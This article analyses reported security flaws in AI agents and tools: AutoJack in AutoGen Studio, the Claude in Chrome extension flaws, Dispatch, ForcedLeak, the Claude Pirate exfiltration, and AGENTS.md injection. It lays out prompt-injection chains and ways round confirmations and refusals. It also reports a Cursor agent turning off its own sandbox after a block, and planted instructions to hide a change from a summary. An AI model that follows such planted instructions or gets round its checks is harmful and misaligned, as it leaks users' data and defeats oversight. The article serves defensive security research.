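Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission over SYSX, and could not specify to the operating system which one to apply. Checking the file name would not have solved this, because some users had good reasons to write to other directories, and a list of forbidden names would have needed updating with every new sensitive file. Each exception to the system's rules made some program insecure and each restriction broke another, and the rule for opening a file eventually had 14 "ands" and "ors". Tymshare then let programs choose between their two authorities, but some soon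 needed more than two.

Hardy's preferred solution was capabilities, which are references that both identify something and give permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write there, because knowing the file's name would not be enough. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined what it means for a program to be free of such attacks and related this to information-flow integrity, roughly the requirement that untrusted input should not influence trusted data.

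A browsing agent does not meet that requirement very well, because prompt injection can change what it does with its owner's permissions. A hostile page can also attack through its scripts, which the agent's browser runs even if the model follows none of the page's planted instructions. The agent would still open such a page if its owner asked for a summary of it.

### AutoJack

On 18 June 2026, Microsoft published an attack of this kind, which it calls AutoJack. It affects AutoGen Studio, a visual interface for building agents with AutoGen, Microsoft Research's open-source framework. The project's introductory page, *AutoGen Studio*, describes it as a research prototype not meant for production use. By default, the program listens only on localhost. Browsing agents are an ordinary use of AutoGen, and its quick-start guide includes one.

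AutoGen Studio can connect agents to MCP servers. Many of these are programs on the same machine, so AutoGen Studio has to be able to start programs. It did this through a WebSocket route whose path began with /api/mcp. Microsoft found three weaknesses there:

- **Origin.** The route was supposed to accept only connections whose Origin header was http://127.0.0.1 or http://localhost. Microsoft says that a page in the agent's browser passed this check.
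- **Login.** AutoGen Studio checks logins in a layer of code that runs before a request reaches its handler, the code that answers it. This layer skipped the MCP routes because the developers expected the WebSocket handler to check the login itself, but the handler never did.
- **Command.** The handler took the name of the program to start, and its arguments, from the web address of the connection. It did not check that the program was an MCP server, so it would also start a command shell.

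AutoGen Studio could require users to log in through GitHub, Microsoft or Google's Firebase service. Each option protected ordinary web requests but not the MCP routes, where the WebSocket accepted anyone. The login feature was experimental and off by default, but when Microsoft introduced it, the company said that WebSocket connections would need a token. A developer who turned on login therefore had good reason to think the MCP routes were safe.

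For its demonstration, Microsoft built a small agent that summarises web pages and gave it the address of a hostile page. The agent opened the page in an automated browser with no visible window. A script in the page connected to AutoGen Studio on port 8081, and within seconds AutoGen Studio opened the Windows calculator under the developer's account. An attacker could have run any command available to the developer in the same way.

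The user in the demonstration supplied the address, but an attacker could also use prompt injection to send an agent to the page. Microsoft says its filter for planted instructions may catch the injection but does not intercept the script that runs afterwards.

AutoGen Studio arguably fits Hardy's story of the confused deputy better than the agent does, though Microsoft applies the term to the agent. AutoGen Studio had the authority to start programs, and it let a caller without that authority choose which program to start. The agent's browser gave the attacker a way to reach AutoGen Studio.

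### Whether an outside page could pass the Origin check

Microsoft's explanation of the first weakness is hard to accept. The company says the check stops a hostile site in a person's browser but fails for an agent, because the agent is a process on the workstation and anything it loads "inherits the localhost identity".

But a person's browser also runs on the workstation. Like the agent's browser, it connects from a loopback address and takes the Origin header from the page, so a script from attacker.example would send that site's origin in either browser. Microsoft says that the script's origin is whatever the agent navigated to and that this origin satisfies the allowlist, but these statements cannot both be true for a page on an outside site.

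Something else must explain why the demonstration worked. The table lists the main possibilities.

| Possible explanation | What would have to be true | Could the developer's own browser be used too? |
|---|---|---|
| The list was not enforced | The server did not compare the Origin header with the list for this route | Yes, from any site |
| The comparison was too loose | The server accepted any origin that began with an approved one | Yes, from a domain name chosen to match |
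| The client wrote its own header | The agent ran the attacker's code outside a browser | No |
| The page came from localhost | The attacker's script was in a page served by the same machine | Yes, if the developer opened that page |

DNS rebinding is not on the list because it would not have helped. The Origin header would still have contained the attacker's domain name.

The server probably did not enforce the list. Microsoft classifies the weakness as "Missing Origin Validation in WebSockets", which describes a missing check rather than one that an agent can defeat. The handler code Microsoft published also has no Origin check, although Microsoft may have shortened the code or put the check elsewhere. The list also contains no port numbers, so a strict comparison would have refused AutoGen Studio's own pages, which came from http://localhost:8081.

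One possible explanation is that the list was meant for a different purpose. AutoGen Studio is built with FastAPI, a toolkit for web servers. In FastAPI's documentation, a list of "allowed origins" is for the browser, which applies it to ordinary cross-origin requests but not to WebSockets. A developer or researcher who saw such a list in the code could easily have assumed it covered both. There is no confirmation that AutoGen Studio's list was of this type.

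Later commentary doesn't settle the question. Business Tech Navigator states that the server did not check the Origin header, but this is weak evidence because its account of the next steps does not match Microsoft's code. The Hacker News (2026) examined two vulnerable builds and found that the handler did not authenticate callers, but it repeats Microsoft's explanation of the Origin check.

The other explanations are possible but fit less well. Microsoft mentions agents with a tool for running code, and such code could forge the Origin header. But an attacker who can already run code through the agent gains much less from AutoJack, unless that code runs under tighter restrictions than AutoGen Studio. The demonstration also used a browser.

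A locally served page is harder to rule out. Microsoft gives the hostile page an outside address, but also describes the demonstration as a "controlled local proof of concept" on a single workstation. If the page came from localhost, it could have passed a check that ignored the port, and the demonstration would not show that a page on the open internet could do the same. In that case, an attacker would first have to get a script into a page served by another program on the developer's machine.

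Who was at risk depends on whether the server enforced the list. If it did not, a developer running AutoGen Studio could have been attacked through their own browser, with no agent involved, because browsers did not yet ask for permission before opening WebSockets to local programs when Microsoft fixed the flaw. An agent would still have made the attack easier, since an attacker may be able to choose which pages it opens and nobody may be watching. If the server enforced the list properly, the attack should have failed from an outside site even with an agent.

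A fairly simple test would help settle this. Someone could run a vulnerable build, open a page from another domain in an ordinary browser, and check whether the server accepts the page's WebSocket connection. Nobody seems to have published the result.

### The fix

The fix is dated 11 March 2026 in AutoGen's commit log, about three months before Microsoft published the attack. According to Microsoft, starting an MCP server now takes two steps. The client first sends the command in an ordinary web request, and the server stores it under a random ID. The client then opens the WebSocket with that ID. The server looks up the stored command and deletes the entry, so the ID works only once. It closes the connection if it does not recognise the ID.

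The developers also removed the MCP routes from the list of paths that skip the login check. Two other groups of routes, /api/ws and /api/maker, are still on that list, so their handlers have to check logins themselves.

The login change does not help developers who leave login off. For them, the protection against web pages comes from the ID. A hostile page might send the first request, but the same-origin policy would normally prevent its script from reading the reply. The server probably returns the ID in that reply, in which case the script could not complete the second step. The ID works somewhat like one of Hardy's capabilities, because it both identifies the stored command and gives permission to start it.

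A program outside the browser can read the reply, so an agent that runs an attacker's code could still complete both steps if login is off. Microsoft does not mention any limit on which programs AutoGen Studio may start in its description of the fix, although it recommends such an allowlist to developers who build on AutoGen.

Microsoft expects to find the same combination in other frameworks: a powerful local service, a check that trusts localhost, and an agent on the same machine that opens untrusted pages. The Hacker News recommends putting the agent and the service in separate containers or virtual machines if both have to run. Each container or virtual machine would normally have its own localhost, whereas two user accounts on one computer share the same one.

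### Which builds were affected

Microsoft says that the vulnerable code was never in a release on PyPI, the Python Package Index, from which most developers install Python software. To check this, it downloaded version 0.4.2.2, which it calls the current release, searched all 55 Python files and found no MCP route. It concluded that the flaw affected only developers who had built AutoGen Studio from the source code on GitHub. *Microsoft fixes AutoGen Studio flaw that enabled code execution* (Toulas, 2026) repeats that people who installed from PyPI "were never exposed".

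That is too broad, because The Hacker News downloaded two pre-release builds from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the vulnerable handler in both. The pepy.tech download statistics page *autogenstudio* independently lists 0.4.3.dev2 as the latest version on PyPI, released on 23 July 2025. It does not show what the build contains, so the finding about the handler depends on The Hacker News.

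Microsoft's own post gives some indirect support. It quotes the rule that skipped the login check and attributes it to "the version on PyPI". The rule contains the text "/api/mcp", which Microsoft did not find anywhere in version 0.4.2.2, so the code cannot come from that version. It could come from one of the pre-releases.

Microsoft is right about the stable release, but PyPI also distributed two vulnerable pre-releases, as The Hacker News reported. The ordinary installation command ignores pre-releases, so only people who asked for one would have received it. Neither is among the eight most downloaded versions on pepy.tech. The eighth had about 1,700 downloads in the quarter to June 2026, so each pre-release probably had fewer. These counts include automated installations, and the pre-releases may have been more popular when they were new.

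Toulas also writes that developers who built from GitHub were affected only "for a short period". But if the build of 23 July 2025 contained the handler, the vulnerable code existed for at least seven and a half months before the fix.

The Hacker News reports that Microsoft knew of no real attacks. When the article came out in June 2026, PyPI had no build with the fix and still offered the two pre-releases. Anyone using one of them could build AutoGen Studio from source at commit b047730 or later. Developers who don't need the MCP feature could instead return to version 0.4.2.2, which does not have the vulnerable route.

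## Trusted websites: three flaws in the Claude browser extension

It is unclear whether AutoGen Studio enforced its Origin check. Anthropic's browser extension did check where its messages came from, but researchers still found three ways to give it instructions without the user's knowledge. The extension, called Claude in Chrome or Claude for Chrome, opens Claude in a panel beside the web page. Claude can read pages, click, type and move between sites, using any accounts the user is logged in to. The extension's approved origin was a website, claude.ai, rather than the user's own machine.

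### How a page sends a message to an extension

Chrome keeps web pages and extensions apart, so a page cannot normally call an extension's functions or read its data. An extension can let a page communicate with it in two ways.

A Chrome extension can list websites under externally_connectable in its manifest, the file that declares its settings. Scripts on those sites can then send the extension messages, and Chrome gives it the origin of each one. A page cannot forge this origin, just as it cannot forge the Origin header.

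An extension can also place a content script in the pages of particular sites. The script can read and change the page's content, detect clicks and send messages to the extension. It usually runs in an "isolated world", where it can access the page's text and buttons but not its JavaScript variables. If the developer chooses the "main world" instead, the script runs as part of the page and Chrome gives it the page's origin.

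Anthropic opened the first channel for a tutorial. When a new user tried an example task on claude.ai, the website sent the extension an onboarding_task message containing a prompt, and the extension passed the prompt to Claude as if the user had typed it. This was a trusted-origin exemption, because text from any other site reached Claude as web content, which Anthropic trains the model to treat with some suspicion.

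### ShadowPrompt and the forgotten CAPTCHA

Koi, a company that monitors browser extensions for businesses, reported the first flaw to Anthropic on 26 December 2025 and later named it ShadowPrompt. The extension's allowlist contained *.claude.ai, which covers every subdomain. One of these, a-cdn.claude.ai, hosted CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated programs) from another company, Arkose Labs.

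Koi's researcher looked for a CAPTCHA component there that would run an outsider's script. The current version, 1.26.0, had no such flaw. But the version number was part of the web address, so the researcher tried lower numbers and found an old, vulnerable version still online. The attack then worked as follows:

1. The victim opens the attacker's page, which loads the old component in an invisible frame.
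2. The attacker's page sends the component new wording for the puzzle. The component does not check which site sent it.
3. The component inserts the wording into its own page as HTML, and a script hidden in the wording runs with the origin a-cdn.claude.ai. Security engineers call this cross-site scripting (XSS).
4. The script sends the extension an onboarding_task message with the attacker's prompt.
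5. The extension compares the origin with *.claude.ai, finds a match and passes the prompt to Claude.

The victim did not have to click anything. In Koi's demonstration, the attacker obtained a lasting access token for the victim's Gmail, Drive and Contacts. Koi counted more than three million users of the extension. Koi's claim that any website could do this needs fewer qualifications than the same claim about ClawJacked, because the attacker did not have to guess a password.

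Anthropic confirmed the report within a day. On 15 January 2026 it released a version that accepts these messages only from the exact origin https://claude.ai. It closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later, because people with older versions of the extension would stay exposed while the old CAPTCHA was online. Koi reported the flaw to Arkose Labs on 3 February. By 19 February Arkose had fixed it, and its server refused requests for the vulnerable page. Koi published its account in March and advises users to have version 1.0.41 or later.

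The narrower rule excluded subdomains, and so excluded the third-party code hosted on them. Borah (2026) writes in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* that third-party code on a company's subdomain inherits the trust people place in the domain, as do old versions that nobody deleted. But Anthropic left the onboarding_task message in place, and it could still carry any prompt the sender chose.

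### ClaudeBleed

On 27 April 2026 LayerX, a browser security company, reported that another extension could send that message. LayerX built a small extension with a content script that ran in the main world of claude.ai. The script sent an onboarding_task message, Chrome correctly gave its origin as https://claude.ai, and version 1.0.69 of Anthropic's extension accepted it. The January rule worked as written, but it could not distinguish Anthropic's script from someone else's on the same page.

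LayerX says that its extension had no permissions. The manifest's permissions list was empty, but the extension still had to declare that it would run on claude.ai. Chrome normally tells users at installation that such an extension can read and change their data on that site. Many useful extensions ask for the same access to every site, so the warning probably would not deter many people.

LayerX used Claude to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, copy source code from a private GitHub repository, and send an email. It also had Claude summarise the last five emails in an inbox, send the summary to an outside address and delete the sent message. Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but LayerX's script could answer for the user, and repeating "Yes, proceed" eventually worked.

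Claude still consistently refused some actions, such as sharing a company's Drive files with outsiders. LayerX got round this by removing words such as "private" from the page, renaming the "Share" button "Request feedback", and telling Claude to click it. To do this, an attacker must be able to alter the Drive page as well as claude.ai. An extension whose own script runs on Drive could probably have clicked "Share" without Claude's help, so this demonstration is weaker evidence than the others that the attack lets an extension do things it couldn't do before.

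Anthropic replied on 28 April that the report duplicated an earlier one, and that a coming release would remove the code that handled the message. According to LayerX, version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept that code and instead added an approval step in Claude's side panel. This was an improvement, because the panel belongs to Anthropic's extension and other extensions cannot click in it.

LayerX found two ways around the new step. Users could choose an "Act without asking" mode, which skipped approvals, and LayerX's extension could detect when that mode was on. It could also start a second side panel that behaved as if the mode were on, even if the user had chosen "Ask before acting". In both cases, the attacker could again send any prompt.

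The Hacker News (2026) reports that in May Anthropic replaced free-form prompts from outside with nine fixed tasks written into the extension. LayerX still used its own instructions in its demonstration on version 1.0.70, so Anthropic probably added the limit in one of the next two versions.

### Nine tasks and a simulated click

Manifold Security, another security company, examined the redesigned extension, reported two problems on 21 May and published them in July. The first concerned how a task starts. Anthropic's content script on claude.ai waits for a click on a particular button and reads the button's task ID. If the ID is one of the nine, the script signals the extension to open the side panel with the matching prompt.

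Browsers attach a property called isTrusted to every click. It is true if the click came from the user's mouse, keyboard or screen, and false if a script in the page simulated it. The script cannot change the value. Anthropic's code did not check this property, so another extension could add a button with the right name to the page, give it one of the nine IDs and simulate a click. An ordinary isolated content script can do this because it has access to the page's buttons. Manifold demonstrated the flaw by typing six lines of code into the browser's developer console on claude.ai, and its logs showed that the extension had accepted a click marked as false.

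The new design limited what an attacker could do with the click:

| | Could the attacker do it? |
|---|---|
| Start a task that reads Gmail, the latest Google Doc and its comments, or Calendar | Yes |
| Start a task on DoorDash, Salesforce or Zillow, or one of three practice tasks | Yes |
| Write or change the prompt | No |
| Skip the approval box in "Ask before acting" mode | No |
| Run the task without approval in "Act without asking" mode | Yes |

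Manifold rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10, or high, in the default mode and 9.6, or critical, in "Act without asking". The second score seems too high for the click alone. The attacker can make Claude read the user's mail but cannot tell it to send the mail anywhere, and the answer appears in a side panel that other extensions cannot read. The danger would be greater if the attacker also used prompt injection. An attacker could email the victim instructions for Claude, or leave them in a comment on a shared document, and then start the task that makes Claude read them. Manifold does not appear to have demonstrated this, and Claude might well ignore the instructions.

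The second problem was that the side panel skipped all permission checks if its web address contained skipPermissions=true. A red warning appeared only after the session had started. By July, only Anthropic's extension could open the panel at such an address, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to exploit this one. LayerX's second side panel in May suggests that such a flaw is plausible.

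Anthropic acknowledged both reports the next day and then closed them. It said the simulated click belonged to the earlier ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It classed the second problem as informative, saying the extension uses the setting only for tasks the user has already asked it to run unattended. That argument is reasonable for the setting as it stood, but not if a later change exposes it.

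Anthropic marked its internal ClaudeBleed report as resolved before 9 June. But Manifold found that the code for both problems was unchanged from its first report in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July. The Hacker News unpacked that version, searched all 90 of its JavaScript files and confirmed both findings. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that Anthropic's May change limited what callers could request without restricting who could make requests.

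### An origin is not an intention

All three flaws come from treating a message's origin as evidence that the user wanted something. On a claude.ai page, Anthropic's code, any scripts from the user's other extensions, and the user's own clicks and typing all have the same origin. Loopback addresses have the same weakness. In January, Anthropic began requiring an exact match, which made the origin check as precise as it can be, but ClaudeBleed still passed it.

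LayerX recommends that the website sign its requests. Signing would stop a script that only copies the message format. It would help less against a script in the main world, which might read the signing key from the page or call the website's own function to sign a request.

Checking isTrusted gives better evidence of what the user wants, because a simulated click would fail the check. Manifold says the fix takes one line, and Anthropic has little reason not to add it. But a hostile extension could still make the task button invisible and place it over something the user was about to click. The browser would mark that click as trusted even though the user didn't intend to start a task. An approval box that names the action, in a panel other extensions cannot access, comes closer to showing what the user wants.

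Anthropic has since relied less on such boxes. *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, an undated Anthropic post from after the July reports, announced that Claude now approves its own actions by default if a separate model, called a classifier, judges them safe. Users can switch this off. The classifier compares each action with the user's original request, and other detectors scan web pages for planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, planted instructions succeeded 3.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5 without these safeguards and never with them.

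Those tests cover instructions hidden in web content. A simulated click is a different problem because it supplies the request that the classifier uses for comparison. If another extension starts the Gmail task, the classifier would presumably approve reading Gmail, since that matches what the user appears to have requested. If the click flaw is still present, the new default may protect users against it less than the July version did, because that version showed an approval box first.

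### Whether a hostile extension has already won

All but the first of these attacks require the user to have installed a harmful extension. Such an extension can already read pages, steal information and act through the user's logged-in accounts, so it is unclear how much Claude adds to the damage.

The objection holds only if the extension already has access to every site. Such an extension can read Gmail directly, so it gains little from using Claude to do so, apart from some convenience and perhaps a better chance of going unnoticed. An extension with access only to claude.ai can read the user's conversations with Claude but not the user's mail. ClaudeBleed gave such an extension access to Gmail, Drive and GitHub, which the user had never granted it. Chrome has separate permissions for each site to keep these two kinds of extension distinct.

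It fails more clearly when Claude can act outside the browser. Gal Weizman of Forever Security, a company that protects workplace computers, describes such a case in *ThisBash Escape*, published on 4 November 2026. Dispatch lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on their computer. Weizman found that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai, so an extension running on that site could send them too.

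In the test, a script sent four prompts asking Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because it did not know the package, but a reassuring follow-up in the user's name persuaded it. The script could click the approval buttons because they appeared in the web page, unlike those in the browser extension's side panel. The package then opened the computer's calculator. A browser extension cannot normally run commands on the operating system, no matter how many websites it has permission to read. Weizman accepts that a malicious extension is "already a serious compromise" but argues that access to a website should not include control of the computer, which seems right.

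According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the researchers say the same method could reach a second computer logged in to the same Claude account, such as a work laptop. They did not demonstrate this, and they reported no real attacks.

The objection also assumes that the user made an obvious mistake. The harmful extension may be a legitimate one that received a compromised update, or one with a flaw that lets an attacker run scripts through it. Playtech's *Breșă în Claude pentru Chrome* reports that Google plans to ban Chrome extensions that manipulate AI assistants. A ban may keep some hostile extensions out of the store but does little about flaws in legitimate ones. Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, describes extensions that could manipulate Claude's browser agent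 as well as those in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

### What Anthropic had fixed by November 2026

| Flaw | Reported to Anthropic | What the attacker needs | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowPrompt | 26 December 2025 | A web page that the victim opens | Fixed; Koi recommends version 1.0.41 or later |
| ClaudeBleed | 27 April 2026 | An extension that runs on claude.ai | Partly fixed; nine set tasks replaced free-form prompts |
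| Simulated click | 21 May 2026 | An extension that runs on claude.ai | Still present in version 1.0.80 (July); no later fix confirmed |
| Dispatch | 14 May 2026 | An extension that runs on claude.ai, and a user with Dispatch turned on | Still exploitable in early November, according to Weizman |

Borah wrote in September that both ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed were closed. But the only ClaudeBleed fix he mentions is version 1.0.70, which he calls partial and says researchers bypassed within a day. Anthropic may have completed the fix after July without announcing it, but Borah's article is not good evidence that it did.

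Anthropic accepted the Dispatch report as valid, though it had already found the issue itself. The researchers say the company told them in October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. According to the help page in early November, Dispatch was closed to new users, but some existing subscribers could keep using it. Weizman says two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, allow the same attack, but has not yet published a test of either.

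Users can reduce the risk by switching off automatic approval and removing extensions that can read or change data on claude.ai. Using Claude in a separate Chrome profile with no other extensions reduces it more, because extensions in one profile do not run in another. A separate profile would not protect Dispatch if the user also logged in to claude.ai from a profile with a malicious extension, because Dispatch commands are sent through the user's account.

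## Lists of approved destinations, folders and commands

Anthropic's browser extension used a list of websites to decide who could send Claude a prompt. Agents also have lists that limit where they may send data, which folders they may use and which commands they may run. These lists matter most after a successful prompt injection, because they can block a harmful action the model attempts. But each entry is only a name, and attackers have found ways to exploit approved names.

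### An approved domain that had expired

Agentforce, a product of the business-software company Salesforce, lets companies build agents that work with their customer records. Some of these records come from Web-to-Lead, a feature that creates an entry for a possible customer, called a lead, when someone submits a form on the company's website. Anyone can fill in the form.

In September 2025 Noma Security, which sells a security platform for AI agents, published an attack called ForcedLeak that started with such a form. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, summarises the planted text, which began with harmless questions, including what colour red and yellow make. It then asked the agent for the email addresses of the company's leads, and to end its answer with an image whose web address contained them. When an employee asked about the lead from the form, the agent followed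 the planted instructions. The employee's browser then requested the image, which sent the email addresses to the server named in the web address.

Salesforce's defence against this was a content security policy, a list of the sources from which the browser may load material for a page. The list still included every subdomain of my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain whose registration had expired. Noma's researchers registered the domain, and the browser then treated their server as an approved source.

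Noma rated the attack 9.4 out of 10, or critical, in a report reproduced in *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025). Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025 and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. On 8 September, Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents' output. It also regained control of the expired domain (The Hacker News, 2025).

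The browser compared the image's domain with the list, but nothing checked whether Salesforce still owned that domain. A list without the expired entry would have stopped this leak. A careful review when the entry was added would not have helped, because the entry was presumably correct then. Salesforce's newer list adds a check before the answer reaches the browser, but it would have the same gap if a domain on it expired unnoticed.

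Documentation can also point agents to names that nobody owns. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt to help agents use their content. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found references to unclaimed names in these files on 120 domains. An attacker who claims one of these names could supply malware to agents that follow the documentation.

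### Anthropic's own address, with an attacker's key

An approved destination can leak data even if its owner never loses control of it. Claude can run code in a sandbox that by default may contact only a short list of domains, most of them for installing software packages. In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that the first domain on the list was api.anthropic.com, which other programs use to access Claude. According to SecurityWeek, network access was on by default on certain plans.

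Rehberger describes the attack in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*:

1. The user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions.
2. Claude follows them and saves private data to a file in the sandbox. In the demonstration, this was the user's most recent conversation.
3. Claude runs code that uploads the file to Anthropic's file-storage service. The code logs in with an API key that the attacker put in the document.
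4. The file arrives in the attacker's Anthropic account, because the key belongs to that account.

The attacker could take up to 30 megabytes at a time and upload several files. The attack worked on Rehberger's first attempt, but Claude then refused the instructions for some time, particularly when the key was visible. Disguising the key did not reliably get around these refusals, but adding a lot of harmless code did. Rehberger gives no success rate.

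Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour, classing it as a model safety issue outside the scope of its programme. He objected that safety deals with accidents, while security deals with adversaries. On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that such flaws were in scope and attributed the closure to a process mistake.

Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that someone could trick Claude into sending private data to third parties. It advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. This is weak protection against an upload that takes a single request, since the file may be sent before the user understands what the code does.

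The problem reappeared in January 2026 in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday office work. Two days after its release, PromptArmor showed that planted instructions could make Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's account in the same way. PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's flaw but not fixed it. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork's list of approved domains was meant to help prevent this kind of leak.

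Here the data went to an approved domain, Anthropic's own, but the list did not restrict which account could receive it. Removing api.anthropic.com from the list would have blocked this route, but Rehberger thinks other approved domains may allow similar attacks. This seems likely because the list also includes GitHub, where anyone can open an account and store files. Excluding every such service would prevent Claude from installing a lot of software. Rehberger instead suggests that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

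### A folder limit that left out background scripts

Many coding assistants now include a browser so the agent can preview a web page it is building or read documentation. On 29 October 2026, Forever Security, the company that found the Dispatch flaw, reported that it had tested the browsers in Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop and found a flaw in each.

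In three of them, a web page stored on the developer's computer could read files it should not have had access to. An ordinary browser prevents a local page from reading the user's other files. The makers of these assistants relaxed this rule for previews, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*.

In Forever's example, an attacker publishes a project that looks like a dull financial report. A developer downloads it and asks the assistant to set it up following the project's instructions. The assistant offers a link to a page in the project, and the developer clicks it. The page finds where to look next by reading hidden index files that macOS leaves in folders the user has opened. On Forever's test machine, it collected login keys for servers, access tokens and other secrets, and sent them out.

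VS Code and Claude Desktop were supposed to confine a local page to its own project folder, but they didn't apply this limit to the page's web workers, which are scripts that a page can run in the background. A worker could therefore read any file on the machine. Codex had no folder limit.

| Tool | Limit on local pages | Reported in 2026 | Vendor's reply | Status at the end of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
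| Codex | None | 27 July | None to Forever; OpenAI told The Register that it was working on a solution | Not fixed |
| VS Code | Project folder, except for workers | 10 September | Microsoft declined the report | Not fixed |
| Claude Desktop | Project folder, except for workers | 23 July | Anthropic declined the report, but accepted a matching one that Noma Security filed a day later | Unclear |

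The dates and replies come from Cornelißen's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026). Cornelißen also found no fixes mentioned in the latest release notes for VS Code and Codex. He notes that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report is partly advertising, but considers the technical details well documented.

The makers of VS Code and Claude Desktop need to apply their project-folder limit to workers too. A stricter list of folders would not have helped, because a single project folder is already a narrow limit. OpenClaw's gateway had a similar problem in February, when its Origin check was sound but covered only some clients.

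The other two flaws did not involve folders. Copilot's browser let a page state its own address and checked only that the text looked like a web address. Forever's page displayed github.com/login above a fake login form, and Copilot gave the agent the same false address. An agent that checked this address against a list of approved sites would have reached the wrong answer, no matter how strict the list was. GitHub fixed this in Copilot 1.1.29 on 13 October, before Forever reported it.

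Hidden instructions on a web page could make Cursor's agent ask the developer to approve a command. After the developer pressed Enter, Cursor's sandbox blocked the command. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack did not work every time, and its success depended on the model. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October without replying to Forever.

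### What it means to trust a project

Microsoft and Anthropic both cited Workspace Trust when they declined Forever's reports. Workspace Trust is a prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project folder. If they say yes, the tool adds the folder to a list and relaxes some restrictions there.

The vendors reasonably argue that the page gains nothing the project did not already have. A developer who trusts a project and asks an agent to set it up will often run the project's installation scripts, which can normally read the same login keys.

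But VS Code and Claude Desktop confine local pages to the project folder, which would be pointless if trusting a project meant giving it access to the whole disk. Opening a report is also different from running an installation script, and a developer who inspected the scripts carefully could still have clicked the link. Anthropic accepted Noma's report, which suggests it did not consider the trust prompt a complete answer, though it has not explained why it treated the two reports differently.

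Weizman, who also wrote up this research, told Help Net Security that the prompt offers "zero protection" because everyone agrees to it, since the assistant is unusable in a project the developer doesn't trust. This is probably too strong, because Weizman also advises companies to check the web pages in every project on their trusted lists, which suggests that the attack depends on that trust. A developer who refuses may be safe. But if refusing prevents the assistant from working, the list mostly records which projects the developer wanted help with, rather than which ones are safe.

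### Instructions in the Downloads folder

Coding agents also take instructions from files in the folder where they start. Codex looks for a text file called AGENTS.md, and Claude Code looks for one called CLAUDE.md. Developers use these files to explain a project's tools and conventions. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*.

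The Downloads folder is a poor choice for an approved folder because websites can put files in it. Popular browsers save downloads there without asking where to put them, and a page can start a download without a click. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that BleepingComputer, a technology news site, checked a demonstration and received a harmless file this way. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but not when an agent reads a downloaded text file.

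Forever began investigating after its software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a malicious package from the public JavaScript library npm. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the researchers assume that a browser saved the file from a website, but this remains unconfirmed.

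Forever then tested Codex with the attacker's file and Claude Code with a file of its own.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Planted file | The AGENTS.md file from the customer's computer | A CLAUDE.md file that Forever wrote |
| What the file asked for | Adding a server to the agent's settings and installing a package | Changing a setting so that requests to the model went through Forever's server |
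| Success rate | More than 90% | About 50% |
| What the attacker gains | A command that runs in every later Codex session, in any folder | The user's login token, and a way to send commands to the agent |

The two percentages can't be used to compare the agents fairly, because the files asked for different things. Forever changed its approach for Claude Code because Claude was much harder to fool, so the 50% is for the attack that worked. The sources also differ on what this figure measures. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports it as the rate at which Claude Code processed remote code. But Help Net Security quotes the researchers' figure in connection with the changed setting, and gives a separate rate of about a fifth for running code within the same session.

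Most of the tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and Forever ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine. Help Net Security does not give the number of attempts, so it is hard to judge how precise the percentages are. The percentages also cover only what happens once the file is in place and the user starts an agent in that folder. About half of Forever's customers run coding agents in Downloads at least sometimes, and Clubic reports that Claude Code was started there more than 1,300 times. These customers may not be typical, but working in Downloads is not a rare mistake.

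Codex already distinguishes between trusted and untrusted folders, and OpenAI could exclude the Downloads folder or ask users about each new instruction file there. Forever's researchers say OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed, but this seems too generous to the vendors.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an earlier test in which a malicious software library wrote an AGENTS.md file while Codex was preparing a project. The file told Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI dismissed the report, replying that the attack added little to the risk of using a compromised library. That is fair when the attacker's code is already running, but it does not apply to the Downloads folder, where the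 attacker starts with only a web page.

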